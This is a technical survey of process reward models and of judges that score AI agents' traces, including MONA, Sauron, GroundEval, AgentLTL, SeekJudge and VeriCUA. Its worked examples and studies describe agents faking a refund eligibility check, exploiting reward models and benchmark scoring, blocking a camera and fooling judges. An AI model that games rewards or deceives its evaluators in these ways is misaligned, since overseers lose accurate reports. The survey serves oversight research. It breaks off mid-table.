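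Choudhury tested his method on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, in at most 30 actions. Training repeats a cycle of three stages. First, the current policy plays many games, which supply the training targets. The target for each pair of state s and action a is its estimated Q-value, averaged over the set G(s, a) of runs that contain the pair:

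Q̂(s, a) = average over the runs in G(s, a) of (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

Next, a process reward model Q learns to predict these targets by minimizing

−[Q̂ log Q + (1 − Q̂) log(1 − Q)]

which is smallest when Q equals Q̂. Finally, the policy learns to prefer actions with high predicted values. The policy πᵢ in round i maximizes

average of Q(s, a) − β · KL(πᵢ ‖ πᵢ₋₁)

where KL measures how far the new policy has moved from the previous one, whose runs trained the reward model, and β sets the penalty for moving.

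The success rate of a model with 3 billion parameters rose from 64.9 per cent to 73.9, 85.8 and 88.1 per cent after successive rounds of training. The much larger GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, scored 65.7 and 76.1 per cent with the same instructions and no training on the game. Within each round, success levelled off as the policy began to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model on fresh runs allowed success to rise further.

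In the run where success fell from 82 to 70 per cent while the process reward kept rising, the reward model had been trained on 10,000 runs. Choudhury looked for a way to detect such a failure without measuring success. He trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree once the policy began to exploit one of them, but all their scores rose together.

Choudhury also tried learning step rewards from demonstrations, in a variant called InversePRM. The reward model learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, without outcome rewards. After two rounds of training on 10,000 demonstrations, the agent succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.4 per cent for an agent trained only to imitate the expert. Such a reward could in principle reflect conduct that outcomes miss. For example, if the expert always checks eligibility before paying,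 the reward model could use a missing check to identify the agent's runs. But it could also use differences in harmless habits, because its training doesn't indicate which differences matter.

Xi and colleagues' reward model M tries to capture both "promise", the chance of success after an action, and "progress", the change in that chance since the previous action. Its training objective is the sum of two losses:

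promise loss = ½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)²

progress loss = [(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

The progress term changes how heavily the training penalizes different errors but keeps the same goal, since a model that predicted every Q̂ exactly would bring both losses to zero. If M is 0.1 too high on two consecutive steps, the progress loss is zero, but if it is 0.1 too high on one and 0.1 too low on the next, the progress loss is 0.04, eight times the promise loss on either step. The term therefore penalizes errors that make a helpful action look harmful or vice versa. Without it, performance fell with every search method the researchers tried.

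Their other change avoids extra rollouts. The target for an action starts from the model's estimate before the action and adds the later changes in its estimates, giving distant changes less weight:

Q̂ₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ is the change in the estimate from one step to the next, and the recorded outcome supplies the value at the end of the run. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 before the first action, 0.6 after it and 0.4 after the second, and the third action completes the task. With γ = 1 and the researchers' λ of 0.95, the target for the first action is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.9025 × 0.6, or about 0.95. Compared with labelling each step by rollouts, this method cut generated text by about half on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and by almost two-thirds on BabyAI, a game of moving objects around a grid.

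Most of the results concern search, in which the agent proposes several actions at each point and the reward model's scores determine which ones to pursue. With a 3-billion-parameter agent and the widest search, success on WebShop was 76.0 per cent with the new method, 57.0 per cent with an outcome reward model and 54.5 per cent with a process model that gave every step the final reward of its run. On TextCraft, a crafting game, the figures were 56.7, 43.3 and 44.3 per cent, in the same order. On BabyAI, the new method led the other process model by only 0.7 points, which means little on 90 test tasks.

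Wider search can also make results worse when the scorer is bad. With a smaller agent on WebShop, widening the search lowered the success rate from 19.5 to 8.0 per cent when the outcome reward model did the scoring, but raised it from 30.5 to 62.5 per cent with Xi and colleagues' model. When they used their model as a training reward on BabyAI and TextCraft, the agent improved more steadily than with the alternatives. They present this result only as learning curves, so it is much weaker evidence than the search results.

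### Withholding later outcomes

Both AgentPRM methods pass credit from the final outcome back to earlier actions, except in Choudhury's variant with demonstrations. This helps an agent learn a necessary but unrewarded first step, such as logging in before posting a comment. Passing credit back can also teach the agent to prepare a deception. Uesato and colleagues described an assistant that earns reward for users' total satisfaction and learns to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They argued that the assistant would have no incentive to change users' preferences if the reward for each action depended only on an evaluation of that action.

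Farquhar and colleagues (2025) turned a version of this argument into a training method called MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for an action includes the rewards that follow it. MONA leaves those out and adds an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later:

ordinary credit = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

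MONA credit = rₜ + approval(sₜ, aₜ)

The agent can still learn to take a first step that helps only later, if the overseer recognises its value. But the overseer's approval must not depend on how the run turned out, because that would reintroduce the later rewards into the agent's training.

Suppose the refund agent enters a false purchase date that is sure to qualify, and two steps later receives a reward of 1 for an apparently proper refund. Ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting gives the false date a credit of 1. Under MONA, the date's credit depends only on the overseer's approval. An overseer who compares the date with the order record will reject it. An overseer who misses the problem still has no reason to prefer the false date to the true one, so MONA can remove the incentive to lie even when the overseer does not detect the lie.

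Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if it passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, and MONA avoided this. In another, an agent had to push a box into a hole in view of a camera. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and collect reward for additional boxes, while the agent trained with MONA did the intended task. In the third, which involved loan applications, ordinary training encouraged a model to pass hidden information from its first step to its second.

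MONA's main drawback is that the agent learns long plans only as well as the overseer can foresee their value. The overseer may not approve a surprising first move that would have led to a better result, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning could have discovered that move by trial and error. MONA also doesn't protect against a trick that works within a single step. An overseer who believes the false claim in trace C will approve of it immediately, so training with MONA would still reinforce it.

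## Tests of judges against recorded events

An overseer will approve of trace C unless it looks for the eligibility check the agent claims to have made. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) describes a judge, Sauron, that must look for such evidence before giving a verdict. Sauron is a language model with read-only tools for searching the trace, the final state of the environment and the files the agent produced.

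### From a task to a verdict

An event-grounded judge starts from criteria that evidence can settle. In one example from Sanayei and colleagues, a user asks a personal assistant to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The task has 30 criteria. One requires the stored savings goal to be $20,000 in the final state. Another requires the agent to have consulted the user's Chase account before it reported the total. A third requires the report's figure for Amazon spending to match the account data the agent retrieved.

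Software can draft such criteria. In Flynt's GroundEval, a program records one run of the agent and uses it to draft the contract of required checks, and a person then corrects the draft. If the recorded run resembled refund trace B, in which the agent never checked eligibility, the draft would omit that check, and the reviewer would have to notice that it was missing.

The judge then finds the events that bear on each criterion. Sauron keeps the trace outside the model's prompt, so the model searches for relevant events and opens only those. For the Amazon criterion, the model found $1,147 in the saved report and $1,832.48 in the account data. When the log doesn't show whether a criterion was met, for example because a tool reports success but nothing changes in the database, the judge checks the environment by reading a stored value, comparing the state before and after the run, or running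 code on a copy of a spreadsheet.

The judge model submits each finding as a claim, with a type of evidence and the location of the source. Software retrieves the source and checks exact claims, such as one about a stored amount. A separate model call checks claims that need interpretation. It receives only the claim and the cited text, so the judge's earlier reasoning cannot influence it. Sauron uses 12 types of evidence, and the table shows eight of them applied to the refund task.

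| What the claim concerns | What the judge must cite | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent called a tool | The call or, for a missing call, the tool's name | The agent never called the eligibility tool. |
| What the agent entered | The call | The agent entered 3 March as the purchase date. |
| The order of events | Two events | The eligibility check came before the payment. |
| A value in the environment | The stored value | The order record gives 3 January as the purchase date. |
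| Whether an action took effect | The call and the stored value | The refund call created a $40 refund in the database. |
| What the agent said | The final response | The agent told the customer that it had checked the policy. |
| A contradiction | Both sources | The agent reported a refund that the database does not contain. |

The remaining types cover other trace content, file values and structure, and missing actions. Comparing the purchase date the agent entered with the date on the order would expose a false entry, but this comparison is made only if a criterion requires it.

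Claims that something did not happen need particular care, because a search that returns nothing may have used the wrong words. Sauron therefore checks every recorded tool call before concluding that the agent never called the eligibility tool.

Finally, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and cites the verified claims behind it, so a reviewer can follow the verdict back to its sources. The judge can mark a criterion about "all" or "every" item as met only if the evidence covers the whole set.

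Some criteria remain undecided because evidence is missing. Sauron has no "unknown" verdict, so it marks these criteria as unmet and notes the missing evidence. The system in *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), which checks whether an agent exploited a flaw in a benchmark's scoring, can return an "Inconclusive" result.

How a developer scores attempts with incomplete logs affects training. Suppose that in a GRPO group of four attempts, two pass, one fails and one has a gap in its log. If the developer counts the attempt with the gap as a failure, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the agent may be penalized for honest work. If the developer leaves that attempt out, the other three get +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, but an agent that has done bad work can then avoid the penalty by making its log unreadable. Leaving attempts out is safe only when the agent could not have caused the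 gap.

### Accuracy on stated criteria

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs of a personal assistant. Two people independently labelled 2,586 criteria as met or unmet, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. The researchers measured accuracy by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's "unmet" verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of unmet criteria that it found).

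They also built 637 pairs of runs, each with one faulty and one clean version. The faults included a deleted tool call, a claim of an action the agent never took, and a write that left the database unchanged. All the judges in the table used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Judge | Evidence besides the agent's answer | F1, all criteria | F1, process criteria | Faults caught | False alarms on clean runs |
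|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | State and trace | 0.96 | 0.97 | 97% | 2% |
| Gandalf | State | 0.92 | 0.90 | 52% | 43% |
| Gandalf with trace | State and trace | – | – | 74% | 7% |
| Archipelago | Changes of state | 0.92 | 0.88 | 58% | 50% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trace | 0.52 | 0.82 | 78% | 42% |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 0.77 | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric with trace | Trace | – | – | 84% | 13% |

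Gandalf scored 0.90 on process criteria without seeing the trace. Some actions leave evidence in the final state, and an agent's account of its own work is often true. But on the pairs with inserted faults, many of which were visible only in the trace, Gandalf did little better than chance. A judge that cannot see the trace can therefore look accurate when the agents in the test are mostly honest.

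Giving Gandalf and Autorubric the trace helped, but Gandalf still missed 26 per cent of the faults and Autorubric missed 16 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours Sauron, because its instructions include looking for contradictions between trace and state, while the other judges used their own general instructions. Sauron's developers also designed the faults.

On 860 criteria drawn from these two tests, removing Sauron's access to the trace lowered its F1 by 0.15. Removing the extra checks on what it had found there lowered F1 by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40 per cent.

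Sauron disagreed with the human labels on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. All but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion, and in 48 of them Sauron applied it more strictly than the annotators did. At this level of accuracy, clearer criteria would probably help more than better evidence.

### Judges that act in the environment

Shi and colleagues compared judges that only read with judges that could also use tools to inspect the environment or search the web. Their benchmark, AJ-Bench, has 155 tasks and 516 runs labelled as successes or failures. 183 runs involve web search, 229 involve files and databases, and 104 involve office software.

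With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. GPT-5 mini improved much more on PowerPoint tasks (from 45.1 to 76.3) than on Postgres databases (from 65.5 to 67.3). This may be because a database trace already contains most of the relevant text, whereas a list of clicks shows little about the finished slide.

A stronger model can make up for a lack of tools. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 by reading alone, while GPT-5 mini with tools scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. Allowing more turns of interaction raised scores, but more reasoning did not reliably do so. Shi and colleagues compared only two models with and without tools, both from 2025, so the benefit of tools may differ for current judges.

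### A program as the judge

Flynt avoids model judges altogether. GroundEval asks an agent questions about a simulated company and scores both the answer and the search behind it. The test had 96 questions in three tracks:

- **Silence** (39 questions) asks whether something happened. Before answering "no", the agent must search the places where a record would be.
- **Perspective** (30 questions) asks what an employee could have known on a given date. The agent may not use later documents or documents that the employee had no right to open.
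- **Counterfactual** (27 questions) asks whether one event would have happened without another. The agent must find records that connect the two, for example through a shared ticket number.

The overall score is

(wₐ · answer + wₜ · trajectory) · (1 − v)²

where v is the rate of violations, such as opening a forbidden document, and the weights wₐ and wₜ depend on the track. On Silence questions, the trajectory counts for 0.7 and the answer for 0.3. A violation rate of 50 per cent cuts the score to a quarter, so right answers cannot make up for frequent violations.

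In one Silence question, the agent had to say whether a page involving an employee called Jamie had been created on a certain date. It answered that no such page existed, but one did, and the agent had never retrieved it. GroundEval gave the answer 0.000 and the trajectory 0.273, for an overall score of 0.191. Flynt then showed the question and the agent's reply to two frontier models. ChatGPT-5.5 scored the reply 0.85 and Kimi-K2.6 scored it 0.90, crediting the agent with checking "all Confluence activity on that date".

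The judges saw neither the trace nor the right answer, so this case shows only that a judge can't detect a missing search from a confident reply. It doesn't show how the same models would have done if they had seen the log, and a single case can't give an error rate.

The overall results raise doubts about the questions. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also answered them without any access to the company's records.

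| Track | Answer score without records | Answer score with search tools |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| Counterfactual | 0.220 | 0.063 |
| Silence | 0.487 | 0.359 |

Access to the records barely helped on one track and hurt on the other two. The agent may have searched badly, or some official answers may be debatable. Flynt notes that a small gain from access can also mean that the wording of the questions reveals the answers. A program gives the same verdict on the same trace every time, so if its contract is wrong, it repeats the mistake.

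### Problems that no criterion mentions

Judges do much worse when they aren't told what to look for. Sanayei and colleagues also ran Sauron on TRAIL, a set of 148 agent traces in which people had marked 841 errors of 21 kinds. Sauron again beat the other judges, but it matched both the location and the kind of only 44 per cent of the errors in the 117 traces from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 10 per cent in the 31 traces from a programming benchmark.

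Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, studied a similar problem in software engineering, where a user needs to know which of an agent's decisions to review. They built three sets of 100 examples. For SpecGAP, they deleted requirements from a task document, and the model had to find behaviour in the code that the remaining text left open. For SilentSwap, they made five changes to each program, all of which contradicted its documentation but passed the existing tests. FeedbackTrace consists of real sessions with coding agents, each cut off before the user objected to a decision, which the model had to identify.

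In FeedbackTrace, a program organizes the evidence before the model reads it. The program links each user request to the agent's actions and replies, groups these links by task, and attaches references to the original text, but makes no judgements.

This helped models find evidence more than it helped them interpret it. With GPT-5.6 Sol on SilentSwap, the score for locating the changed code rose from 0.464 to 0.671, while the score for explaining the change stayed at 0.598. On FeedbackTrace, the model cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61 per cent of sessions, up from 55 per cent. Its score for identifying the decision in question rose only from 0.480 to 0.493, and the best of the eight models reached only 0.518. Two other language models graded these explanations, so small differences mean little.

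Long traces made the task harder. When three of the models read the original sessions, they cited a correct piece of evidence in 67 per cent of the shortest third but 42 per cent of the longest third. Organizing the evidence recovered about 11 points of that loss.

A judge can also flag the right step for the wrong reason. Pisupati and colleagues had people rate 1,131 critiques that model judges wrote about individual steps in 225 customer-service and data-analysis runs. The raters found 49 per cent of the critiques correct. In another 26 per cent, the judge flagged the right step but explained the error badly, and in the remaining 25 per cent it should not have flagged the step.

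| Judge | Critiques | Correct | Right step, poor reasoning | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

Qwen3's critiques were correct slightly more often than those of GPT-OSS at high effort, but Qwen3 wrote only 148 correct critiques, compared with 250 for GPT-OSS. It therefore missed many errors that GPT-OSS found. The raters looked only at flagged steps, so the dataset cannot be used to count the errors that every judge missed.

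The middle category matters for training. A developer who uses only the verdict would penalize the right step in 75 per cent of these cases, but training the agent on the written critique would also teach it a poor explanation in about a third of those.

### What the judge does not see

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 customer-service episodes on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and compared several ways of scoring them. The benchmark's own method compares the final database with a target, while a model judge reads the conversation. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time when it scored the same episodes twice, but it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2 per cent of episodes.

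The benchmark's score can also be wrong. Cao and colleagues found that many runs with the right final state had broken the rules, so Im had two people label 120 episodes for correctness and compliance with policy. They confirmed 11 cases where the agent had changed the database against policy, for example by cancelling a reservation when it should have refused. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on whether it had the policy document or the full transcript. A stronger model passed six. With the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes.

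A simple rule caught all 11 without a model, which shows how much the judge overlooked. The rule compares whether the task called for a database change with whether the log contains one. It could not replace the judge, because it relies on the benchmark's answer key to establish whether a change was called for, and a deployed service would not have that key. It also ignores which record the agent changed and what the agent did beforehand, so it would pass all three refund traces.

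Im also tested automatic checks that could stop the agent before it changed the database, but they did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the episodes Im examined, the checks rejected valid requests because they read a summary of the evidence that omitted the order status and the customer's authentication. A judge can therefore make mistakes when its summary leaves out relevant events, even if those events were recorded.

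In other cases, the transcript never contained the evidence. Zheng and colleagues had people check 456 of more than 31,000 public runs for attempts to exploit the scoring, and 69 per cent of those checked contained at least one. BenchShield identified such exploits with 96 per cent accuracy, while a detector given only the transcript was 36 per cent accurate. For comparison, answering "yes" for all 456 runs would be 69 per cent accurate.

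BenchShield did better because it uses records from the computer that hosts the test. These records show what the agent could access, what the scoring program received and where the reward came from. An agent's transcript often omits all three. Even complete records can't show whether an agent solved the intended problem or merely satisfied a weak test, so BenchShield has a model judge that from the relevant evidence.

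Judges are also vulnerable to text that the agent wrote itself. *Gaming the Judge* found in January 2026 that rewriting the agent's reasoning alone can sharply raise the share of bad runs that judges accept. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text in the trace or the environment could also mislead Sauron's model-based checks.

### From a test score to a reward

The F1 scores in these tests are weak evidence of how well a judge would work as a reward. Suppose a test has 100 good runs and 100 bad runs. A cautious judge accepts 60 good runs and 8 bad ones, while a lenient judge accepts 90 good and 62 bad. With good runs as the positive class, both judges have an F1 of 0.71. But bad runs make up 12 per cent of the runs the cautious judge would reward and 41 per cent of those the lenient judge would reward. For training, a developer needs to know the false-positive rate, which is the share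 of bad runs that the judge accepts. It is 8 per cent for the cautious judge and 62 per cent for the lenient one.

A low false-positive rate applies only to the runs in the test, and training changes which runs the agent produces. Suppose a developer repeatedly collects runs, keeps those the judge accepts and trains the agent to imitate them. At first, the agent works honestly in 99 runs out of 100 and succeeds in 60 per cent of those. In the remaining run, it uses a trick that the judge always accepts. If the judge makes no other mistakes, its accuracy is 99 per cent.

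The filter keeps every trick but only 60 per cent of honest attempts, so each round of training multiplies the ratio of tricks to honest attempts by 1/0.6, or 1.67. After nine rounds, half of all runs use the trick, and the judge's accuracy has fallen to 50 per cent even though the judge has not changed. If honest attempts succeeded 90 per cent of the time, reaching that point would take about 44 rounds. A judge that is safe to train against on easy tasks may therefore be unsafe on hard ones.

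An agent can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes only if they are repeatable. A judge that makes the same mistake whenever it sees a certain kind of trace rewards the agent for producing more such traces, while one that wrongly accepts one run in a hundred at random only slows learning. The judge that repeated 98.2 per cent of its verdicts in Im's study was also consistent in its errors. Sanayei and colleagues have not yet used Sauron as a reward, and they caution that catching inserted faults does not establish that it would withstand an agent trained to exploit it.

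## Training experiments in which the trace score is the reward

Researchers have already trained agents on other trace scores. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) scored tool calls with a program that checks them against written rules. Two other papers from 2026 used learned judges to train computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software by reading screenshots, clicking and typing.

### Rules over tool calls

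AgentLTL treats a trace as a list of tool calls, each with a tool name, arguments, a result and a position in the list. Its rules are written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Three of its operators are:

- G φ: φ holds at every point from now on.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later point.
- φ W ψ: φ holds until ψ does, or throughout if ψ never does.

For example, G(search → F cite) requires the agent to follow every search with a citation at some point. In the refund task, (not refund) W check forbids the agent from issuing a refund before it checks eligibility. Rules can also range over values in the trace, as in "the agent must later close every file it opened".

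A program tests each rule on the recorded trace and computes a compliance score:

C = 1 − (weight of the violated rules) / (weight of all the rules)

Elkoussy and Perez sort the rules into six layers, each with its own weight. The last column of the table gives a possible rule for the refund task.

| Layer | Weight | Refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choice of branch | 2.0 | The agent calls the refund tool and not the rejection tool. |
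| 2. Arguments taken from the prompt | 1.5 | It looks up the order number in the request. |
| 3. Overall sequence | 4.0 | It looks up the order, checks eligibility and pays, in that order. |
| 4. Order of pairs | 3.0 | It checks eligibility before it pays. |
| 5. Number of calls | 3.0 | It checks eligibility exactly once. |
| 6. Exact arguments | 1.0 | The check uses the purchase date in the order record. |

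The weights add up to 14.5. Trace A, with its real check, satisfies every rule and scores 1. Traces B and C contain no eligibility call, so they violate the last four rules and score 1 − 11/14.5 = 0.24. The false claim in C doesn't affect its score, because the program never reads it.

### The training run

The training tasks use arithmetic tools with uninformative names such as "tool_a". A prompt might tell the model to call one tool several times to get a list of numbers, send each number to one of two other tools depending on its value, and add up the results with a fourth tool. A program carries out the procedure, records its calls as the reference trace, and derives the rules from that trace.

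Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on 300 such tasks, sampling 16 attempts at each. The reward was

R = 0.5 · compliance + 0.25 · answer + 0.25 · closeness

The answer term is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Closeness is e⁻ᵈ, where d measures how much the agent's tool calls differ from the reference trace. A missing call, an extra call and a wrong tool each add 1 to d, and the right tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5.

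Applied to the refund task, with trace A as the reference, the formula gives these rewards:

| Trace | Compliance | Answer | Closeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one honest check | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B and C: no check | 0.24 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| A check with a false purchase date | 0.93 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| An honest check, repeated before paying | 0.79 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.74 |

The reward clearly separates an honest check from no check, but it scores an agent that enters a false date higher than one that checks honestly twice. Elkoussy and Perez gave exact arguments a low weight so that one early arithmetic mistake would not ruin the whole score. That makes sense for arithmetic, but in the refund task the agent can cheat through the argument.

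The trained model did much better on all the held-out tasks:

| Test tasks | Number | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns, new numbers | 83 | 0.564 | 0.850 | 4.8% | 67.5% |
| Trained patterns, some with extra calls | 100 | 0.619 | 0.769 | 12.0% | 46.0% |
| Unseen patterns | 39 | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Unseen tool names | 39 | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
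| Full benchmark, longer tasks | 360 | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

Accuracy rose by 38.5 points both on unseen patterns and with unseen tool names. Compliance rose by 17.5 points on unseen patterns and by 12.5 with unseen tool names. Each set has only 39 tasks, so the accuracy gain is 15 more correct answers per set. Still, the model had clearly learned more than the names of the tools. It also cut its average number of calls on the full benchmark from 50.5 to 9.1, mainly because it stopped cycling through tools without making progress.

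Accuracy rose from 13.3 to 46.7 per cent on benchmark tasks with no counterpart in training. Elkoussy and Perez regard this gain as their strongest evidence of a transferable skill, but the tasks all come from a single template.

The model got much worse at one trained pattern, a small nested loop. The original model solved six of seven test tasks and the trained model solved one, while compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. According to Elkoussy and Perez, the original model had passed almost vacuously, with short traces in which it never carried out the loop. That explains its high compliance better than its six correct answers, which had to match an exact integer.

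The experiment doesn't show how much the trace terms contributed, because it includes no run with the answer reward alone and none that drops either trace term. The trace terms probably helped early on, because compliance can rank the attempts in a group even when none of them is correct. But the reference trace contains a full solution, so training the model to imitate reference traces might have worked as well, which Elkoussy and Perez did not test.

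### Whether tool outputs support the answer

Elkoussy and Perez also tested a grounding rule, but did not use it as a reward. The rule requires every file path, function name and other identifier in the agent's answer to appear in a file the agent opened. They asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 Python code repositories. Some runs used a default prompt, and others a strict prompt that told the agent to answer only from files it had read or refuse. The table divides the 1,917 runs by whether the answer was correct and whether it was grounded.

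| Model | Prompt | Correct, ungrounded | Correct, grounded | Wrong, ungrounded | Wrong, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Default | 7.5% | 3.4% | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Strict | 3.8% | 4.1% | 41.6% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Default | 49.7% | 0.0% | 50.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Strict | 59.4% | 0.3% | 36.9% | 3.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Default | 48.8% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 1.6% |
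| Gemma-4-31B | Strict | 44.7% | 3.4% | 42.2% | 9.7% |

Almost all the correct answers from the two larger models failed the rule. The smallest model passed it much more often but was usually wrong. With the default prompt, 7 per cent of its grounded answers were correct, compared with 16 per cent of its ungrounded ones. An agent can satisfy the rule by opening the wrong file and then naming that file in its answer.

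A refusal also satisfies the rule, because it contains no names to check. Under the strict prompt, refusals made up 92 per cent of the grounded runs from Qwen3.5-397B and 71 per cent of those from Gemma. If this rule were the only reward, an agent could earn it most easily by refusing every question.

Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models often answered from memory instead of reading the code. Some surely did, but an agent also fails the rule if it sees the correct path in a directory listing and never opens the file. Their evidence that models relied on memory is also inconsistent. They write in the main text that accuracy fell from 52 to 24 per cent as repositories became less popular, which would fit recall from training data, but their detailed results give 52 per cent for the least popular repositories and 24 per cent for the most popular.

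### SeekJudge: searching a condensed timeline

Hand-written rules are harder to apply to screenshots. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that rules can't list every valid result and break when an application or website changes. They ran a judge built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, over about 1,000 runs labelled by rules. The judge and the rules disagreed on 71 runs, and a person who didn't know which verdict came from the judge agreed with it on 48 of them.

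Showing a judge more screenshots can make it less accurate. In a test of an existing judge, adding other screenshots from the same run to the one that settled the verdict lowered the judge's F1 from 68 to 61. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not lower it, so the competing content caused the drop rather than the length of the input.

SeekJudge therefore divides the work among four roles, all played by one model with 9 billion parameters:

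- **Condense** compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes down what changed.
- **Ground** identifies what the agent clicked, since the raw record gives only coordinates.
- **Seek** reads the resulting text timeline and decides which screenshot to inspect and what to ask about it.
- **Analyze** answers that question from the one screenshot.

Seek and Analyze can repeat this exchange for up to eight rounds. Seek then scores the run from 0 to 100 on seven dimensions, such as completion and the reliability of the evidence for success, and assigns each step to one of nine classes. A small regression model turns the scores into one number for the run, and a fixed table turns each class into a step score between −0.15 and +0.15. The reward for a run of N steps is

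R = run score + 2 · (sum of the step scores) / N

Suppose a ten-step run completes two sub-goals, worth 0.15 each, and contains one wrong action, worth −0.15. If the other steps are neutral, the step term adds 2 × 0.15/10 = 0.03. Because the formula takes an average, an agent can't raise its reward without limit by adding approved steps, as it could if step rewards were summed.

On AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs labelled by people, SeekJudge reached an F1 of 76.6, compared with 67.1 for hand-written rules. It accepted 79 per cent of the successful runs, while the rules accepted 56 per cent. But 26 per cent of the runs SeekJudge accepted had failed, compared with 16 per cent for the rules. On a harder set that Wan and colleagues built, SeekJudge reached an F1 of 74.2, compared with 82.2 for a human expert. SeekJudge found only a third of the erroneous steps in that set.

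Wan and colleagues then used GRPO to train two agents on desktop tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses rules to check the final state. They trained separate copies of each agent for web browsing, presentations and operating-system tasks. The baseline reward was the verdict of OSWorld's rules, and they also compared two earlier model judges, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. The table gives average success on held-out tasks, always measured by OSWorld's rules. The last two columns show how much the second agent's pass rate rose on its training runs, as measured by its training reward and by OSWorld's rules.

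| Reward | Test success, UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Test success, Qwen3-VL-8B | Rise by own reward (Qwen) | Rise by rules (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's rules | 22.9% | 30.2% | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% | 30.1 | 5.1 |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% | 7.9 | 5.0 |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% | 13.7 | 9.5 |

SeekJudge beat the rules by an average of 3.3 points, or about 2.9 standard errors, even though the results were scored with those same rules. Most of the lead came from UI-TARS. The standard error reflects variation between repeated runs, not the uncertainty from having only 12 to 23 test tasks in each domain.

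On the training tasks, the rules produced the higher success rate, 56.2 against 48.9 per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B. Each domain had at most 24 training tasks, so the agents trained on rules may have learned more that was specific to those tasks.

The step scores contributed less than the overall result might suggest. Wan and colleagues compared several versions of the reward for UI-TARS on presentation tasks. Test success was 30.4 per cent with the rules, 35.9 with a pass or fail from SeekJudge, 33.6 with its continuous score, and 38.8 with the continuous score plus the step term. The full reward beat the pass-or-fail reward by 2.9 points, about the difference expected by chance between two identical runs. Giving each step its own credit, instead of the same credit for the whole run, brought no consistent improvement and lowered UI-TARS's average by 3.4 points.

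SeekJudge also did not completely replace the rules, because Wan and colleagues fitted the regression model used in training to about 1,000 of the untrained agents' runs, which OSWorld's rules had labelled. In the presentation tasks, a version fitted to other data still beat the rules as a reward, with a success rate of 36.5 per cent.

The last two columns of the table give some evidence of gaming. With CUAJudge as the reward, 25 points of the apparent improvement did not appear in the rule-based scores. With SeekJudge, the gap was 4.2 points. Rules can also be wrong, so some of that gap may reflect valid work that they rejected.

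### VeriCUA: probing the final environment

Screenshots may not contain the evidence a judge needs, for example of whether the agent saved a file or changed a setting in a closed menu. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to look for such evidence after the agent has finished.

The judge reads the agent's actions and last screenshots, writes three to five conditions for success, and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It sends any unresolved conditions to a probe, a separate model that operates the live application and reports what it finds. The judge can use the probe twice, for up to 15 actions each time.

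The probe's success depends on the judge asking for the right check. In one example, the judge had to find out whether a presentation setting was off. The trained judge told the probe to look under Tools and then Options, and the probe found the setting in two steps. A judge without this training named only the setting, and the probe took nine steps without finding it.

Wang and colleagues first trained the judge on successful examples from a larger model, then by reinforcement learning with these rewards:

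| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
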